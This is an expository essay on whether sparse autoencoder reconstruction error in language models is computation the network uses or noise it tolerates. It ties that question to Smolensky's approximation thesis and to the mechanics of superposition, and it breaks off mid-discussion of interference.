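# Whether the error left by sparse autoencoders is computation the network uses or noise it tolerates

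## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out, and three things the error can be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models, where a single internal state mixes information about many things. An SAE separates this mixture into parts that a person can often name. The sum always leaves out some of the original state, and researchers call the missing portion the SAE error, or sometimes "dark matter".

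Researchers still disagree about what the error consists of. It could be noise that the network ignores, or it could hold information that the network uses, in which case a description in terms of the SAE's features misses some of the computation. The answer affects how far an SAE-based account of a model can be trusted. It also bears on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's older claim that symbolic descriptions of neural networks are only ever approximate.

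### Activations, features and the autoencoder

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network has a vector of numbers called the activation, written x. The activation that one layer passes to the next is called the residual stream. In the open models that SAE researchers study most, this vector has a few thousand entries.

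A single entry in an activation vector rarely means anything on its own. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than a vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. On this view, a true feature is a variable that the network represents and uses, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When the variable is present, the activation contains some amount of that direction. Nobody has a list of the true features of any language model, and an SAE is an attempt to recover such a list from examples.

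The SAE takes an activation through an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives one score for every direction in the SAE's dictionary. The sparsity rule sets nearly all of these scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its surviving coefficient, adds the results together and adds a fixed offset. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write this as

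f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Sae(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where σ is the sparsity rule and f(x) is the list of coefficients. The dictionary is much larger than the activation: the smallest in their release has 16,384 directions and the largest about a million.

A dictionary feature is one of these directions together with the coefficient it receives on a given input. Lieberum and colleagues call dictionary features "latents" to distinguish them from any features the model itself may have. An SAE may contain a dictionary feature that matches no true feature, and it may lack a true feature that the network uses.

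Sparsity rules differ. Early SAEs used ReLU, which keeps every positive score, and added a penalty on the sum of the coefficients during training. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores and drops the rest. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope, keeps a score if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE has learned for that feature. Training then minimises

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second counts the active features and charges λ for each. The charge makes some omission worthwhile even for an ideal SAE. Suppose a feature contributes an amount w along a unit direction at right angles to everything else. Including it lowers the squared distance by w² and costs λ, so the SAE does better to leave it out whenever w² is smaller than λ.

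What remains is the SAE error:

SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x)

So x always equals Sae(x) plus the error exactly. This split depends on the SAE and does not exist in the network itself. Two SAEs trained on the same layer split x differently.

### How researchers measure the error

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of dictionary features active on one token. The standard measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the error divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1.

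Neither figure involves the rest of the network. To measure how the error affects the model's output, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace x with Sae(x), and run the later layers on the result. They then compare this output with the original model's, using two measures. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise in the loss means worse prediction. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens has moved, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It also reflects changes that may not affect the loss, such as probability moving from one wrong token to another.

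The error can look large by one of these measures and small by another, as it does for one much-used SAE. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an evaluation page for a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model, reports an L0 of about 80 out of 16,384 dictionary features and an explained variance of 0.75. The reconstruction therefore misses about a quarter of the variance (an FVU of about 0.25). Yet inserting it raises the cross-entropy loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, and the KL divergence is 0.10. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 19 with its own activations and 1 in 21 with the reconstructions.

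Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it on a scale where a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and zero ablation, which replaces the whole activation with zeros, scores 0%. For the layer 12 SAE, zero ablation raises the loss to 12.44, so the score is 1 − 0.11/9.50, or about 99%. This score makes the SAE look better than it is because zero ablation is such a weak baseline. A loss of 12.44 corresponds to a probability of about one in 250,000 for the correct token, and almost any reasonable reconstruction would score high by comparison.

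Lieberum and colleagues use the plain rise in loss as their main measure and note that FVU does not measure the error's causal effect. Their results support this. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, which are added to the stream. FVU was roughly the same at all of these sites, but the rise in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that the stream is a bottleneck through which all earlier layers reach all later ones, so even a small error there can harm the model's predictions.

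### Functional error, tolerated noise and the autoencoder's own mistakes

People who discuss SAE error tend to treat it as one of two things. The first is functional error, meaning that later layers use its content and it changes the network's output. This is plausible because a finite dictionary may leave out features that are rare or faint. The second is tolerated noise, which is variation that arises in the network itself and that later layers filter out. One likely source is interference, the false signal that arises when features share overlapping directions. At layer 12, the SAE leaves out a quarter of the variance, but the predictions get only slightly worse. This fits the noise reading well but doesn't rule out functional error, because a few per cent of the variance could cause all of the damage.

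Both readings assume that all of the error was in x to begin with, but the SAE itself may create part of it, which is called introduced error. If the SAE activates a feature that is not there, then x − Sae(x) contains that feature with a minus sign, although the network never represented it on that input. If the SAE gives a feature too small a coefficient, the shortfall also becomes part of the error, although the dictionary has the feature and the SAE found it.

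Wrong coefficients have a well-understood cause in the older ReLU design. The penalty on the sum of the coefficients pushes every one of them down, an effect known as shrinkage. For a unit direction at right angles to the others, with true coefficient w and a penalty of α per unit, the loss (w − v)² + αv is smallest when the SAE's coefficient v equals w − α/2. With α = 0.6, a true coefficient of 3 becomes 2.7, and anything below 0.3 becomes zero. TopK and JumpReLU remove the penalty on size, and Shu and colleagues present avoiding shrinkage as one of the main reasons for designs like TopK. Still, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. This is only weak evidence of wrong coefficients, because leaving features out also shortens a reconstruction.

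Counting an SAE's mistakes directly requires knowing the true features, so the activations have to be synthetic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. They trained several kinds of SAE with only 4,096 dictionary features each, because they think SAEs for real language models are also always too small. They scored each dictionary feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which is 1 only when a detector misses nothing and raises no false alarms. The best design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers, trained on the same activations with labels for the true features, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So the activations contained most of the information, but the SAEs didn't extract it cleanly.

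In the same experiment, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let more features be active at once, the SAEs missed fewer true features but switched on more that should have been off. Squared error combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show this tradeoff. The researchers also tried matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. As the researchers packed the true features more tightly together, these SAEs explained more of the variance by fitting the overlap between features, but their dictionaries matched the true features less well. A smaller SAE error can therefore accompany a less accurate account of what the network represents.

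*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in its simplest synthetic setting, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that shares its budget of active features across a batch of activations. A plain TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of the features. The amount of introduced error therefore depends a good deal on the SAE's design, and is hard to detect from the reconstruction score. These results do not establish how much introduced error there is in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the settings of their synthetic data are guesses.

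Engels and colleagues put the possibilities into one equation. They assume that only some of what a network represents takes the form of linear features, so that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a remainder:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here yᵢ is the direction of a true feature and wᵢ its coefficient. Dense(x) is whatever no small set of directions can capture. The SAE's dictionary covers some of the true features, and covers them imperfectly, with estimates ŵᵢ and ŷᵢ in place of the real values. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives

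SaeError(x) = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + Absent(x)

Introduced(x) = Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ), over the features in the dictionary

Absent(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, over the features outside it

The introduced term has the opposite sign in the published appendix. This report reverses that sign so that the three terms add up to x − Sae(x).

The equation sorts the error by its origin, not by whether the network uses it. Absent features are functional by definition, since a true feature is one that the network uses. The network may or may not use the dense component. Engels and colleagues allow that it might be Gaussian noise, but also that it might hold features that the network encodes in some nonlinear form. Later layers could well read such features. Introduced error exists only in the reconstruction, so it affects the network only when someone puts the reconstruction into the model.

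### A worked example

Take four directions y1 to y4, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The activation and its reconstruction are

x = 3y1 + 0.4y2 + 0.2y4

Sae(x) = 2.7y1 + 0.5y3

The dictionary has y1 and y3 but lacks y2, and y4 is noise that no later layer reads.

| Direction | Amount in x | Amount in Sae(x) | Error | Squared error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
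| y1 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | coefficient too small |
| y2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | feature absent from the dictionary |
| y3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | feature wrongly switched on |
| y4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | nothing: unread noise |

The directions are at right angles, so the squares add, giving a squared error of 0.54, about 6% of the squared length of x. Introduced error (y1 and y3) makes up 0.34 of this, the absent feature 0.16 and the noise 0.04, so nearly two thirds of the error comes from the autoencoder. An experimenter who does not know the four directions sees only a vector with a squared length of 0.54.

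The obvious test is to delete the error and measure whether the model performs worse. Deleting the error from x leaves Sae(x), so this is the same as replacing x with its reconstruction. The replacement removes 0.4 of y2 and adds 0.5 of y3, so any drop in performance could come from either change.

Suppose that, ignoring y1, the output depends on a single quantity r, which a later layer computes as a times the amount of y2 plus b times the amount of y3. In a network with a = 1 and b = 0, r is 0.4 with the real activation and 0 with the reconstruction, and the whole drop comes from the missing feature. In another network, with a = 0 and b = −0.8, r falls from 0 to −0.4. The deletion test gives the same result for both, even though the second network doesn't use y2 and its drop comes entirely from a feature that the SAE made up.

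Full recovery after adding the error back is not evidence that the network was using what the SAE left out, because SAE(x) plus the error is x. Both networks therefore recover completely, and would do so whatever the error contained. Adding the error restores y2, but it also removes the false y3 and raises y1 to its original value.

A harmless deletion is more informative than a harmful one. If inserting the reconstruction changes almost nothing over many inputs, the network tolerates both the omissions and the mistakes, at least for the outputs measured, unless their effects cancel. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, for example, r is 0.4 both before and after, although the network reads both directions. Such cancellation can easily happen on one input but is hard to sustain over thousands. When a deletion is harmful, we can't tell whether the omissions or the mistakes are responsible until we separate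 them. Adding only 0.4y2 to the reconstruction would do this cleanly, but it requires knowing the true directions. Engels and colleagues try to get around this by measuring how much of the error a linear map can predict from x.

Researchers who edit features often encounter the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and they usually work around it. In an image model, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps the original activation and adds only the change in the feature under study, because reconstruction "may introduce errors across all dimensions". *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) also retains the error term when intervening on a language model, to avoid degrading performance. This is sensible for studying a single feature, but it keeps the whole error without separating it into kinds, so these studies cannot show what the error does in the network.

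*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that SAE error can cancel changes introduced by the autoencoder itself. Li removed one dictionary feature at one layer of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open language models, and measured the effect on the TopK SAE at the next layer. In most cases, a few features there crossed the cutoff and switched on or off, making their coefficients jump. Decoded back into an activation, those jumps typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. The SAE error also changed, cancelling the excess. In a ReLU SAE, where coefficients rise smoothly from zero, the corresponding figure was only 0.045, so the excess comes from the TopK rule, not the language model.

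Li also inserted predicted new coefficients into the smaller model while holding the error at its old value. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, and Li measured the gap between its scores for the right and wrong forms. With the more accurate of two sets of predicted coefficients, the estimated change in that gap was off by 0.285 on average, while predicting no change would have been off by 0.237.

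## Why only error that the network uses would support Smolensky's approximation thesis

SAE error is relevant to an older dispute about how neural networks can be described. Smolensky's approximation thesis, from *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), is that a network's behaviour follows exactly from the numbers inside it but only approximately from any description in terms of concepts. Most kinds of SAE error would not support this thesis, although people can often name an SAE's features, which can make the error look like a measurement of Smolensky's approximation.

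### Neural, subconceptual and conceptual descriptions

Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of its neighbours through weighted connections. In the 1980s their main rivals worked in what Smolensky calls the symbolic paradigm, where a model of the mind is a program that manipulates symbols by rules. The symbols stand for the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky's thesis is about the "intuitive processor", his name for whatever produces perception, practised movement, fluent language and other skilled performance without conscious rule-following.

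He describes such a system at three levels. The neural level consists of neurons and synapses, and the conceptual level consists of the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. The subconceptual level lies between them and consists of the units of a connectionist network, which stand for features too fine for ordinary words. In a well-known model of the English past tense, for example, "go" and "went" belong to the conceptual level, while the model's subconceptual units respond to features such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one.

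In these networks a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The units interact through simple equations, but the patterns interact in complicated ways that an analyst can usually work out only approximately. Smolensky concludes that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A conceptual description will be incomplete, purely qualitative, or true only up to some approximation or idealisation, and may be more than one of these.

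How accurately a conceptual description captures a connectionist network depends on the task. Smolensky expects the description to be a good approximation when the network follows explicit rules one at a time, as a novice does, and a rough one for intuition. A symbolic program on an ordinary computer has an exact description at the conceptual level.

Smolensky thinks symbolic models approximate connectionist models the way classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. This relation is looser than the one between a program and the machine code that runs it, which agree exactly. Classical mechanics works very well for large, slow bodies but fails elsewhere, and quantum mechanics explains where and why.

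One of Smolensky's examples resembles SAE error. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee should leave the pattern for coffee. The result includes a hot brown liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain, which belongs to coffee only when the coffee is in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee gives a different result. If we describe the original pattern as "cup" plus "coffee", we typically leave out a part that comes from the interaction of the two concepts and belongs to neither alone.

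### When the symbolic description becomes exact

Smolensky names several idealised conditions under which the approximation becomes exact. He illustrates one with a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. The units change their values hundreds of times until the network settles into a state that fits the constraints in its weights. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time to settle, the network provably always reaches the correct answer. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, then describes its answers exactly, although nobody wrote the law into it as a rule. With too little time or contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can and may violate Ohm's law.

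A purely linear network is another exact case. Suppose the next state of the network is x′ = Wx, where W holds the weights. Let the columns of a matrix Y be the patterns that stand for concepts, so that x = Yc, where c lists how much of each concept is present. If there are as many patterns as units and no pattern is a combination of the others, then

c′ = Y⁻¹WYc

The concepts therefore follow a law of the same form as the units, with different weights. Most useful networks are not linear, since each unit passes its weighted sum through a threshold or a curve. In these networks, the law for concepts holds only approximately.

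In a reply to his critics in the same journal issue, Smolensky adds that symbolic description becomes valid only in the limit, as the number of units or the strength of the connections goes to infinity, as the time for processing or learning does the same, and as the overlap between vectors stored in memory goes to zero. At zero overlap, the stored items no longer interfere with each other.

The condition on overlap matters most for SAEs. Superposition requires some overlap, so a model that relies on superposition never reaches the limit. Its behaviour may still come close to the ideal, because a network that filters out the interference could act as though the overlap were zero.

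### The argument from functional error

Whether SAE error supports the approximation thesis depends on its kind, for the following reasons:

1. The thesis concerns what determines behaviour. It denies that a conceptual description can predict exactly what the network does.
2. A higher-level description can be exact about a computation and inexact about the magnitudes that carry it out.
3. Tolerated noise alters magnitudes and not outcomes, so it is no evidence for the thesis.
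4. Introduced error comes from the autoencoder, so it is evidence about the instrument and not about the network.
5. SAE error can therefore support the thesis only if some of it is functional.
6. If the functional error consists of absent features, a larger dictionary would capture it. Such error shows only that the present dictionary is approximate.
7. The thesis therefore gains support only from functional error that would remain however many features of the same kind the dictionary had.

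The claim that the thesis concerns behaviour rests on Smolensky's own account of levels. He holds that if a level has an exact description, anyone predicting high-level behaviour can ignore all levels below it. A symbolic modeller can therefore ignore how a computer stores its symbols, and a connectionist can ignore what the units are made of. In his reply to critics, he similarly defines a system as having an exact higher-level description if its higher-level characteristics change and interact exactly as described. He includes the circuits of an ordinary computer among the lower levels that can support such a description.

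Those circuits run on voltages, which never exactly match their nominal values. Suppose 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts stands for 0, and a logic gate receives 4.7 volts. The gate treats anything above 2.5 volts as 5, so it gives the same output that it would give at 5 volts. Describing the input as "1" is therefore exact about the computation, even though it is wrong about the voltage by 6%.

Suppose ten such wires feed a device that adds their voltages and switches on if the total exceeds 48 volts. Someone who describes the input as ten 1s, at 5 volts each, predicts a total of 50, which would switch the device on. The real total is 47, so it stays off. The error on each wire is still 0.3 volts, but now it changes the outcome, because this device responds to magnitudes that the gate discards. The size of an error therefore cannot show whether a description captures the computation.

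Introduced error is weak evidence for the thesis because, even if every SAE makes mistakes, that doesn't show that there is no exact list of features to find. The SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiment made mistakes even though a correct list existed.

SAE error can support Smolensky's thesis only if the network uses it, but the thesis could be true even if the network uses none of it. An SAE describes the network's state at one layer, whereas Smolensky's main reason for the thesis concerns how patterns interact over time. The SAE's features might capture everything that later layers use and still combine in ways that no manageable set of rules could predict.

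### An incomplete dictionary and an approximate level

If an experimenter finds functional error and eliminates it by adding the missing features to the dictionary, then the error came from the old dictionary being incomplete, not from describing the network by features.

In his reply, Smolensky calls a position of this kind revisionist and lists it as a rival to his own. Revisionists expect symbolic theory to be exact once connectionist research has corrected it. The philosopher William Bechtel, one of the commentators, had proposed applying the thesis only to current symbolic accounts, not to later ones revised in light of connectionist work. On that reading, absent features would be enough to support the thesis, but the thesis would then be about the symbolic theories of 1988, not about the conceptual level.

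A longer list can also become exact but too long to be useful. In the coffee example, a third entry for coffee in a cup would capture the liquid touching porcelain. But if every pair of concepts had its own interaction, a dictionary of 16,384 features would need about 134 million more entries for the pairs alone. Smolensky's word "tractable" excludes such a list. Two other commentators, Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields, argued that a consistent mapping from patterns to concepts would give an exact conceptual account in principle. Smolensky answered that existence in principle was not the issue, because an account has to be usable for building models, making predictions and giving explanations.

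Listing the units themselves is even easier. A dictionary with two directions for every entry of the activation vector, one positive and one negative, reconstructs any activation perfectly. Nearly every entry would need an active feature, so the description would not be sparse. It would just repeat the subconceptual description, which Smolensky predicts is exact. "Features of the same kind" must therefore mean features that are active a few at a time, keep a stable meaning across inputs, and form a list of manageable length.

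Under those restrictions, functional error should fall towards zero as the dictionary grows if the only problem is that the dictionary is incomplete. If description by features is itself approximate, the error should level off above zero, even after the experimenter has excluded the autoencoder's own mistakes. The dense component in Engels and colleagues' equation, which no small set of directions can capture, would make the error level off in this way if later layers use it.

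No finite series of dictionaries could fully settle the matter. If a model has very many rare features, each doubling of the dictionary might recover only a few more of them, and the error would fall so slowly that it seemed to level off. Telling a slow decline from a true levelling off would require a good estimate of how many rare features remained. Evidence for the thesis would therefore have to include some reason to think the remaining error has the wrong form for a dictionary feature, for example because it depends on how several features combine.

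### Degrees of tolerance

Tolerance is a matter of degree, not all or nothing as in the argument so far. Almost any change to an activation slightly changes some of a language model's next-token probabilities, so whether noise counts as tolerated depends on which outputs an experimenter measures and how much change they allow.

Averages can also hide rare failures. The layer 12 SAE described earlier raises the loss by 0.11 per token on average. It might make every token slightly less likely, or it might equally leave nineteen tokens in twenty unchanged and make the twentieth nine times less likely. If noise in the network changes the outcome in even a few close cases, a description that omits the noise will mispredict those cases.

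This objection is partly right. Noise that changes an outcome is not harmless on that occasion, and it makes the higher-level description inexact. The same is true of ordinary computers, where a voltage can occasionally stray far enough to flip a bit. Engineers still treat the program as the right account of what the machine computes and call the flipped bit a fault. A conceptual description of a language model could likewise include a small probability of error without tracking the noise in detail, although it would then predict only how often errors occur, not which outputs they affect.

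Smolensky also expects conceptual description to be only roughly right for intuition, and fluent language is one of his examples of intuition. If noise flipped only one output in ten thousand, the description would be a very good approximation, which is closer to what he says about conscious rule-following. The amount of functional error therefore matters, and an experiment has to report how often outputs change and by how much.

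### Whether any numerical mismatch would do

Smolensky may have meant something stricter by "precise" than the argument assumes. He defines the state of the intuitive processor as a vector of numbers, and a description that gets any of those numbers wrong is, in one sense, imprecise. On this reading, every SAE error would support the thesis, including noise that no later layer uses.

An exchange about thermostats gives this reading some support. In his commentary, the computer scientist David Touretzky described a thermostat by a simple rule that turns the furnace on when the temperature falls below a set point and off otherwise. When the switch closes, its contacts bounce and the heat flickers for a few milliseconds, which the rule does not predict. Touretzky asked whether the underlying network's effects on human language are as trivial as this bounce, or whether they shape the structure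 of language. He saw no convincing evidence yet that they were profound.

Touretzky assumed that Smolensky would discard the rule and model only contacts and springs. Smolensky replied that he would write equations for the bounce and derive the rule from them as an approximation. The derivation should also give the rule's limits, such as how long the bounce obscures it and whether it fails when the temperature swings too fast for the thermostat to settle. So he was willing to call a rule approximate because of a very small departure from it. But the bounce differs from the missing 0.3 volts at the logic gate because the bounce reaches the furnace and changes its output.

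Robert Van Gulick complained in another commentary that the article never explains what "exact", "complete" and "precise" mean. Smolensky's reply partly answers this with a definition that concerns how higher-level characteristics change and interact. The definition would make no sense if every mismatch in magnitude counted, because no computer keeps its voltages at exactly their nominal values. No program would then be an exact description of any computer, and Smolensky's contrast between computers and connectionist networks would disappear. On that stricter reading, the approximation thesis would be true of ordinary computers too, and it could be established without an SAE.

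Van Gulick also doubted that an exact description exists at any level, and suggested looking for the level with the most illuminating generalisations. Smolensky agreed that this question matters but thought researchers also had to ask whether symbolic descriptions are exact. If they are, connectionists should build networks that carry out symbolic operations. If they are only approximate, connectionists should look for new forms of memory, attention and structure that suit networks and only roughly resemble the symbolic versions.

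### Whether dictionary features are concepts

The approximation thesis is about concepts, and dictionary features may not be concepts. In his reply, Smolensky distinguishes his levels by meaning, with consciously accessible concepts at the conceptual level and finer things beneath them at the subconceptual level. He adds that, in a connectionist model, the conceptual level consists of patterns over many units and the subconceptual level consists of single units.

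A dictionary feature can belong to different levels under these two criteria. It usually involves many units, so by its form it belongs to the conceptual level, but its meaning may be much finer than any everyday concept. A feature that marks a plural subject matches a category that people consciously use to describe grammar. One that responds to a fragment of a word in a particular kind of text would be more like the sound features in the past-tense model.

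If most dictionary features are subconceptual, SAE error tests a different claim from Smolensky's, that a sparse list of fine-grained features can capture everything the network uses. An SAE that did capture all of this would not contradict Smolensky, who never denied that exact description is possible below the level of concepts. He explicitly excluded from his argument models that apply symbolic rules to subconceptual features, as much of linguistics does.

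A failure to remove the functional error would be more informative. If concepts are built entirely out of the finer features, a description in terms of concepts cannot contain more information than one in terms of those features, so any functional error the features leave would also be missing from the conceptual description. Functional error that cannot be removed could therefore support the approximation thesis even if the dictionary were subconceptual. This inference assumes that concepts are built this way, and it would fail if people's concepts matched something in the network that the dictionary had missed.

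### From approximation to elimination

Some philosophers thought the thesis had more radical consequences than Smolensky allowed. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary in the same issue, Stich assumed for the sake of argument that accurate laws of cognition exist only at the subconceptual level. He inferred that theories at the conceptual level are false, just as classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is true. He then argued that the symbols in those theories do not exist, which is eliminativism about mental symbols.

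Stich knew that a false theory can be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but they exist, whereas caloric, the fluid Lavoisier thought caused heat, does not. Stich found no accepted rule for telling these cases apart, so he asked whether anything in the new theory could be identified with what the old theory had posited, and he called the answer a judgment call.

In Stich's view, symbols are like caloric. When someone stops believing a proposition and starts believing its opposite, a symbolic model adds a "not" to a separate, identifiable structure. When someone learns what an echidna is, the model adds a new symbol. Retraining a connectionist network instead adjusts weights throughout the network, and Stich expected that generally no stable group of units would stand for the proposition before and after.

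Smolensky accepted that, strictly speaking, the higher-level theory is wrong if the lower-level one is right, but he rejected the eliminativist conclusion. He pointed out that the kinetic theory of heat eliminated caloric but not thermodynamics. He similarly expected symbols to survive as abstract entities that emerge from the activity of units, though not as the hard, separate objects they are in a program. He relied on what he called the principle of approximate explanation. If the lower-level theory implies that the higher-level laws hold approximately in certain circumstances, then those laws can explain what happens there. He thought most such phenomena would have no other explanation.

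Two other commentators, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, doubted that this middle position was possible. If nothing in the network corresponds to structured symbols, they argued, a symbolic theory can at best match the network's inputs and outputs, and its explanation is a fantasy. If something does correspond to them, the network merely implements the symbolic theory. Smolensky answered with the coffee example. The patterns for coffee in different contexts are similar but not identical, and their similarity plays nearly the same role as repeated use of a single symbol. The symbolic explanation is then approximately right about the mechanism as well as the outputs.

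Defenders of a later position, moderate eliminative connectionism, argue that Smolensky is committed to both of Stich's conclusions despite appearances. They agree with Smolensky that higher-level theories will remain useful, but expect non-symbolic theories to gradually replace symbolic ones. They also argue that the principle of approximate explanation gives his view no special advantage, because it doesn't show that the surviving higher-level theories must be symbolic.

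Functional error in an SAE would not decide between these positions, even if no larger dictionary could remove it. It would show that a list of features does not capture everything the network uses, but some of the listed features might still be real, as Ptolemy's planets were. Stich's test applies to the features themselves. Researchers can add or remove a single direction and observe what the model does, a kind of independent manipulation that Stich thought connectionist networks did not allow. An effect on the output does not prove that the network uses the direction as a variable. But if many dictionary features passed stricter tests, Stich's comparison with caloric would be hard to maintain, however much functional error remained.

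## How superposition produces noise, and how a network can tolerate it

If SAE error is mostly noise that later layers filter out, the usual candidate for its source is superposition, because features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have the same features but enough dimensions to represent them without overlap.

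This suggestion leads to the strongest version of the view that the error is noise. On this view, the real computation is the one the larger network would carry out, and a good list of features describes it exactly. Anything else in the activation is a by-product of fitting that computation into too few dimensions.

### Why storing extra features pays

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

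Storing two features in opposite directions causes very little error when the features are rare. If only one is active, the other gets a negative score, which the ReLU sets to zero. They cancel and cause an error only when both are active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes this tradeoff for independent features that each fire with a small probability p. The benefit of storing one more feature is proportional to p, and the error from interference is proportional to p². If each feature fires on one token in a thousand, both fire on one token in a million, so leaving the extra feature out is never the best solution in this model.

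*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. In alternating interference, feature A is present without B, and the network must not detect B. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must not mistake the combination for A at twice its strength. Toy models tolerate a good deal of alternating interference but seem to learn arrangements without much simultaneous interference, which is harder to filter.

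### The size of the interference

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, x = Σ wⱼyⱼ, where each direction yⱼ has length one. A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of x with yᵢ:

yᵢ · x = wᵢ + Σ wⱼ(yᵢ · yⱼ), summing over all j other than i

The score for feature i is its own strength plus interference, which is the sum of each other active feature's strength times its overlap with i. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81. A single active feature at strength 1 gives each neighbour a false score of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every score before the ReLU removes all the false scores but also lowers the true one to 0.69.

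The simplest assumption for a large network is that feature directions are random. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature's score has a standard deviation of √(k/d). The residual stream of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 3,584 dimensions, so with 60 active features the score's standard deviation is about 0.13.

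A threshold can separate most of these false scores from the true ones, which lie near 1. The table gives the expected number of mistakes per token when 16,384 other features are inactive.

| Threshold | Inactive features that pass | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.6 |

These figures come from a calculation that assumes independent random directions, equal strengths and roughly normal scores, not from measurements of a model. The assumption of normal scores is mild. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ball and the Box* that when the entries of the feature directions are normal, the inactive scores are exactly normal for a fixed length of x. The other two assumptions are much less realistic. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.6 gives the fewest mistakes overall. It is above the halfway point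 because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so there are many more chances to mistake an inactive feature for an active one.

The same threshold also misses faint features. A feature at strength 0.3 will usually score below 0.6, and lowering the threshold to catch it would let in more than a hundred false ones. If every score lies within ε of the true strength, a threshold can separate active from inactive features only when the weakest active one is stronger than 2ε. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) divides ε into a share for interference and a share for noise already in the vector, so more noise leaves less room for interference.

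If later layers use thresholds, they cannot reliably detect individual faint features, so an SAE that drops small coefficients may lose little that the network could have used. This would support the view that the SAE's error is noise the network tolerates. But a layer can still combine many faint features that are evidence for the same conclusion, because their contributions add up faster than independent noise does.

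### How a false score becomes part of the activation

Overlap between directions does not by itself produce SAE error. The vector x is still exactly Σ wⱼyⱼ, so an SAE that had every direction and found every strength would reconstruct it perfectly. Interference appears in the scores read from the vector, and it becomes part of the error only if the SAE or the network uses a false score.

If two directions y1 and y2 overlap by 0.3 and x = y1, the score for y2 is 0.3 even though y2 is not active. If the SAE's encoder uses this score as y2's coefficient and correctly gives y1 a coefficient of 1, the reconstruction is y1 + 0.3y2, and the introduced error is −0.3y2.

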